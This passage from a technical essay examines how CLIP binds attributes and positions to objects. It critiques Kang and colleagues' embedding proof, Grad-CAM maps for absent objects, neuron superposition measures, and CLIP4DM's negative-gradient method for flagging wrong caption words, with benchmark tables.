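For the first photograph, the model scores the right caption higher. A map for "dog" can highlight exactly the dog in both pictures, and hiding the dog can lower all four scores. But the model scores the "left" caption higher wherever the dog is, so position has no influence on which caption it chooses. The double difference 0.31 − 0.30 − 0.31 + 0.30 is zero, and it would have to be positive for the model to distinguish the two arrangements. Testing "brown" requires a similar comparison, with the dog's and the cat's colours exchanged.

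This test is still needed with pair values. Whether "left" fits depends on the word, the dog's position and the cat's position together, and a formula with only single and pair effects has no term for an effect of all three.

### Can one embedding hold the pairing?

Kang and colleagues argue that CLIP's binding errors are unavoidable for any model that compares one image vector with one text vector by cosine similarity. Their proof has two steps. First, they show that the ideal embedding of an image with two objects is the sum of the two single-object embeddings, scaled to length one. Second, they assume that an attribute moves an object's embedding slightly towards the text embedding of the attribute:

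$$i(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,i(x)+p\,t(a)$$

Here $i(x_a)$ is the image embedding of object $x$ with attribute $a$, and $\delta$ is small. If two objects are equally close to each attribute word, the added vector $p\,t(a)$ is the same for both. The sums for a black dog with a white cat and for a white dog with a black cat then both contain dog, cat, black and white. The two images therefore have the same embedding, and no later processing of it could tell them apart.

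The second step assumes most of what it is supposed to prove. If "black" adds exactly the same vector to every object, the pairing is lost as soon as the vectors are added. An embedding could also contain a small component for the combination. Suppose dog, cat, black, white and each of the four colour-animal combinations have directions at right angles to one another, and a black dog is

$$\text{dog}+0.3\,\text{black}+0.3\,\text{(black dog)}$$

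before scaling. The two scenes then have a cosine of 2.18/2.36, or 0.92, instead of 1. This arrangement meets all the conditions that Kang and colleagues set for objects and attributes. If the captions use the same directions, the right one scores 1 and the swapped one 0.92, and with a multiplier of 100 the right caption is about 2,000 times as probable.

Kang and colleagues added random noise to their formula and found that the swapped scenes stayed almost parallel, but the example shows that a small difference can be enough to tell them apart. The size of the embedding is a more serious constraint. A ViT-L/14 embedding has 768 dimensions, while 100 objects in 11 colours already make 1,100 combinations. Their vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, so some would interfere with others.

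Evidence from the trained model also contradicts the strict version of the claim. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear classifiers to read an object's attribute from CLIP's image embeddings alone and from its text embeddings alone. The classifiers succeeded with both, which would be impossible if scenes with swapped attributes had the same embedding. The paper concludes that both kinds of embedding contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, and that the problem is how CLIP aligns images with texts.

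The remedy Kang and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the proof. They keep CLIP's encoders unchanged and compute the cosine between every text token and every image token, which gives a 30 by 197 grid for ViT-B/16. A small two-layer convolutional network, trained on roughly 20,000 samples, turns the grid into a new score. For words such as "above" or "left of", which don't correspond to an object, they replace the row of cosines with a fixed random pattern that marks the word.

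| Test | Guessing (%) | CLIP ViT-B/16 (%) | New score, trained on COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes in synthetic scenes (CLEVR-bind) | 25.0 | 20.2 | 39.9 |
| Attributes in photographs (ARO) | 50.0 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
| Positions of objects (WhatsUp) | 25.0 | 30.5 | 63.7 |

The gain for positions is large, and much of it depends on the fixed patterns. In a version trained on synthetic images, leaving out these patterns reduced accuracy on WhatsUp from 62.6% to 48.6%. A small network that received only the two final embeddings scored only 25.4%. Kang and colleagues take this low score as support for their proof, but the network's failure to learn a rule from limited training doesn't show that the embeddings lack the information.

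In the grids, words for an object tended to have low cosines with the patches on that object, which agrees with the inverted patch maps. The small network can learn to use this reversed pattern, so the tokens can still be useful. With the new score, however, accuracy at naming flowers fell from 67.7% to 43.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the loss as minimal. Because the score is new, its success doesn't show that the original match score uses the pairing.

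### A heatmap for a green square that isn't there

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for binding errors in Grad-CAM heatmaps of ViT-L/14, using two pictures with two prompts each. In a picture of geometric shapes, the map for "a green circle" fell on the green circle. The picture had no green square, and the map for "a green square" was split between the red square and the green circle. In a picture of a dog behind a flower pot, the map for "a dog" was concentrated on the snout, face and paws, while the map for "a dog behind a pot" was scattered over the dog, the pot and the background.

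Even a model that binds colour to shape perfectly could produce the split map, which the team reads as a binding failure. The red square matches "square" and the green circle matches "green". If both raise the score for "a green square", a faithful map should highlight both, even when the score is low. The rescaled map has a peak whatever the score. A better test for a binding error would compare the caption's score for this picture with its score for a picture of a green square and a red circle. The map for "behind" is also hard to interpret, because the relation has no region of its own and evidence for it could lie on the dog, on the pot or where they meet. A useful control would be the map and score for "a pot behind a dog".

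Another reason for doubt is that the team read activations and gradients at the final MLP layer. If this is the feed-forward network of the last transformer layer, the patch gradients there are zero. The weights for any map that isn't blank would then have to come from the class token, so the map would be close to a patch similarity map and would have the same tendency towards inversion.

In the second half of the study, the team looked for a cause in single neurons. They made 500 pictures of simple shapes, using five shapes, six colours and five positions (16 features in all), and recorded 24,576 neurons in the image encoder. For each neuron, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each feature occurred. One neuron in layer 16 responded most strongly to circles, squares and the colour pink. The team calls this representation of several features by one neuron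 superposition, and suspects that it causes binding errors.

To test the link, they measured the superposition of each pair of features over the 1,000 most selective neurons:

$$S(f_1,f_2)=\sum_n\frac{a^{(n)}_{f_1}+a^{(n)}_{f_2}}{\sum_j a^{(n)}_{f_j}}$$

Here $a^{(n)}_f$ is the share of feature $f$ in the counts for neuron $n$. These shares add up to one for each neuron, so $S$ is the total for one feature plus the total for the other. Two neurons that each respond half to red and half to squares give $S=2$, and so do one neuron that responds only to red and another that responds only to squares. The sum hides the pairing, as it does in a heatmap. Multiplying the two shares within each neuron would have avoided this.

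Feature pairs with a higher $S$ had embeddings that were closer together and easier to confuse. The team calls the correlation weak, which doesn't fit its conclusion that superposition is a key bottleneck. The confusion measure also tests single features, such as red or square, not which colour belongs to which shape.

### Prompts that should fail

Benchmarks rarely test maps for absent objects. Box accuracy in the gScoreCAM experiments and score contrast in the CLIP Surgery experiments both require an object to compare the map with, so they only use prompts for objects in the picture. The pointing game of Moeller and colleagues has the same restriction. A method that highlighted the most striking object for every prompt could therefore do well on pictures with one main subject, and the flaw would go undetected because no prompt names an absent object.

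A separate test used false captions. One set contained 100 COCO captions in which one object had been replaced by hand with another plausible one, and a second set was generated automatically. The match score fell in 95.2% of the COCO pairs and 89.1% of the generated pairs. The pair value between the replaced word and the original object's box fell in 95.2% and 74.1%, respectively. In the generated set, the match score therefore often fell when the pair value at that box did not.

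Most heatmap methods also discard the negative values that could mark an error. Nam, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, kept them and used them to find wrong words in captions. Their method, CLIP4DM, works on the text encoder:

1. The software computes the gradient of the match score with respect to each attention weight in the last three layers and multiplies it by the weight.
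2. It averages the products over heads and layers without applying a ReLU.
3. It reads off the values for the attention from the closing marker, whose output becomes the text embedding, to each word.
4. It flags words whose value lies below a small negative threshold.

The method flagged "snowboard" in the caption "A man riding snowboard down a snow covered slope" when the picture didn't show one. With a ReLU, the word's value would be zero, the same as for a word that makes no difference.

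On FOIL, a set of COCO captions in which one noun is wrong, the wrong word had the lowest value in 73.2% of cases with ViT-B/32 and 83.6% with the larger ViT-H/14. The captions average about 11 words, so guessing would succeed roughly one time in ten. Nam and colleagues also tried hiding each word in turn and flagging the one whose removal raised the score most. They describe this method as slower but more accurate, yet in their own tests on a related dataset it was less accurate, at 56.6% compared with 71.6% for the gradients.

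A correct word can have a negative value. The match score is a cosine, so the value can be negative merely because the word does less than the others to align the text embedding with the image. On prompts written by users of image generators, human annotators judged only 36.5% of the words that ViT-H/14 flagged at a lenient threshold to be wrong. The method also works less well when the whole caption is far off, because the gradients then spread over many words and few words fall below the threshold.

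Word-by-word values are least useful for binding. At a stricter threshold, the method found 33.7% of the wrong nouns but only 18.7% of the wrong adjectives and 13.0% of the wrong prepositions. Nam and colleagues also combined the flagged words with the match score and tested the result on SugarCrepe, where the model must choose a correct caption over an altered one. The table shows ViT-L/14's accuracy.

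| Change in the wrong caption | Match score alone (%) | With flagged words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute added | 71.53 | 84.25 |
| Object replaced | 94.07 | 92.07 |
| Two objects swapped | 60.41 | 57.96 |
| Two attributes swapped | 62.31 | 58.26 |

The flagged words helped when the wrong caption contained an extra attribute, but they made the result slightly worse for swaps, where every word fits something in the picture and only the arrangement is wrong.
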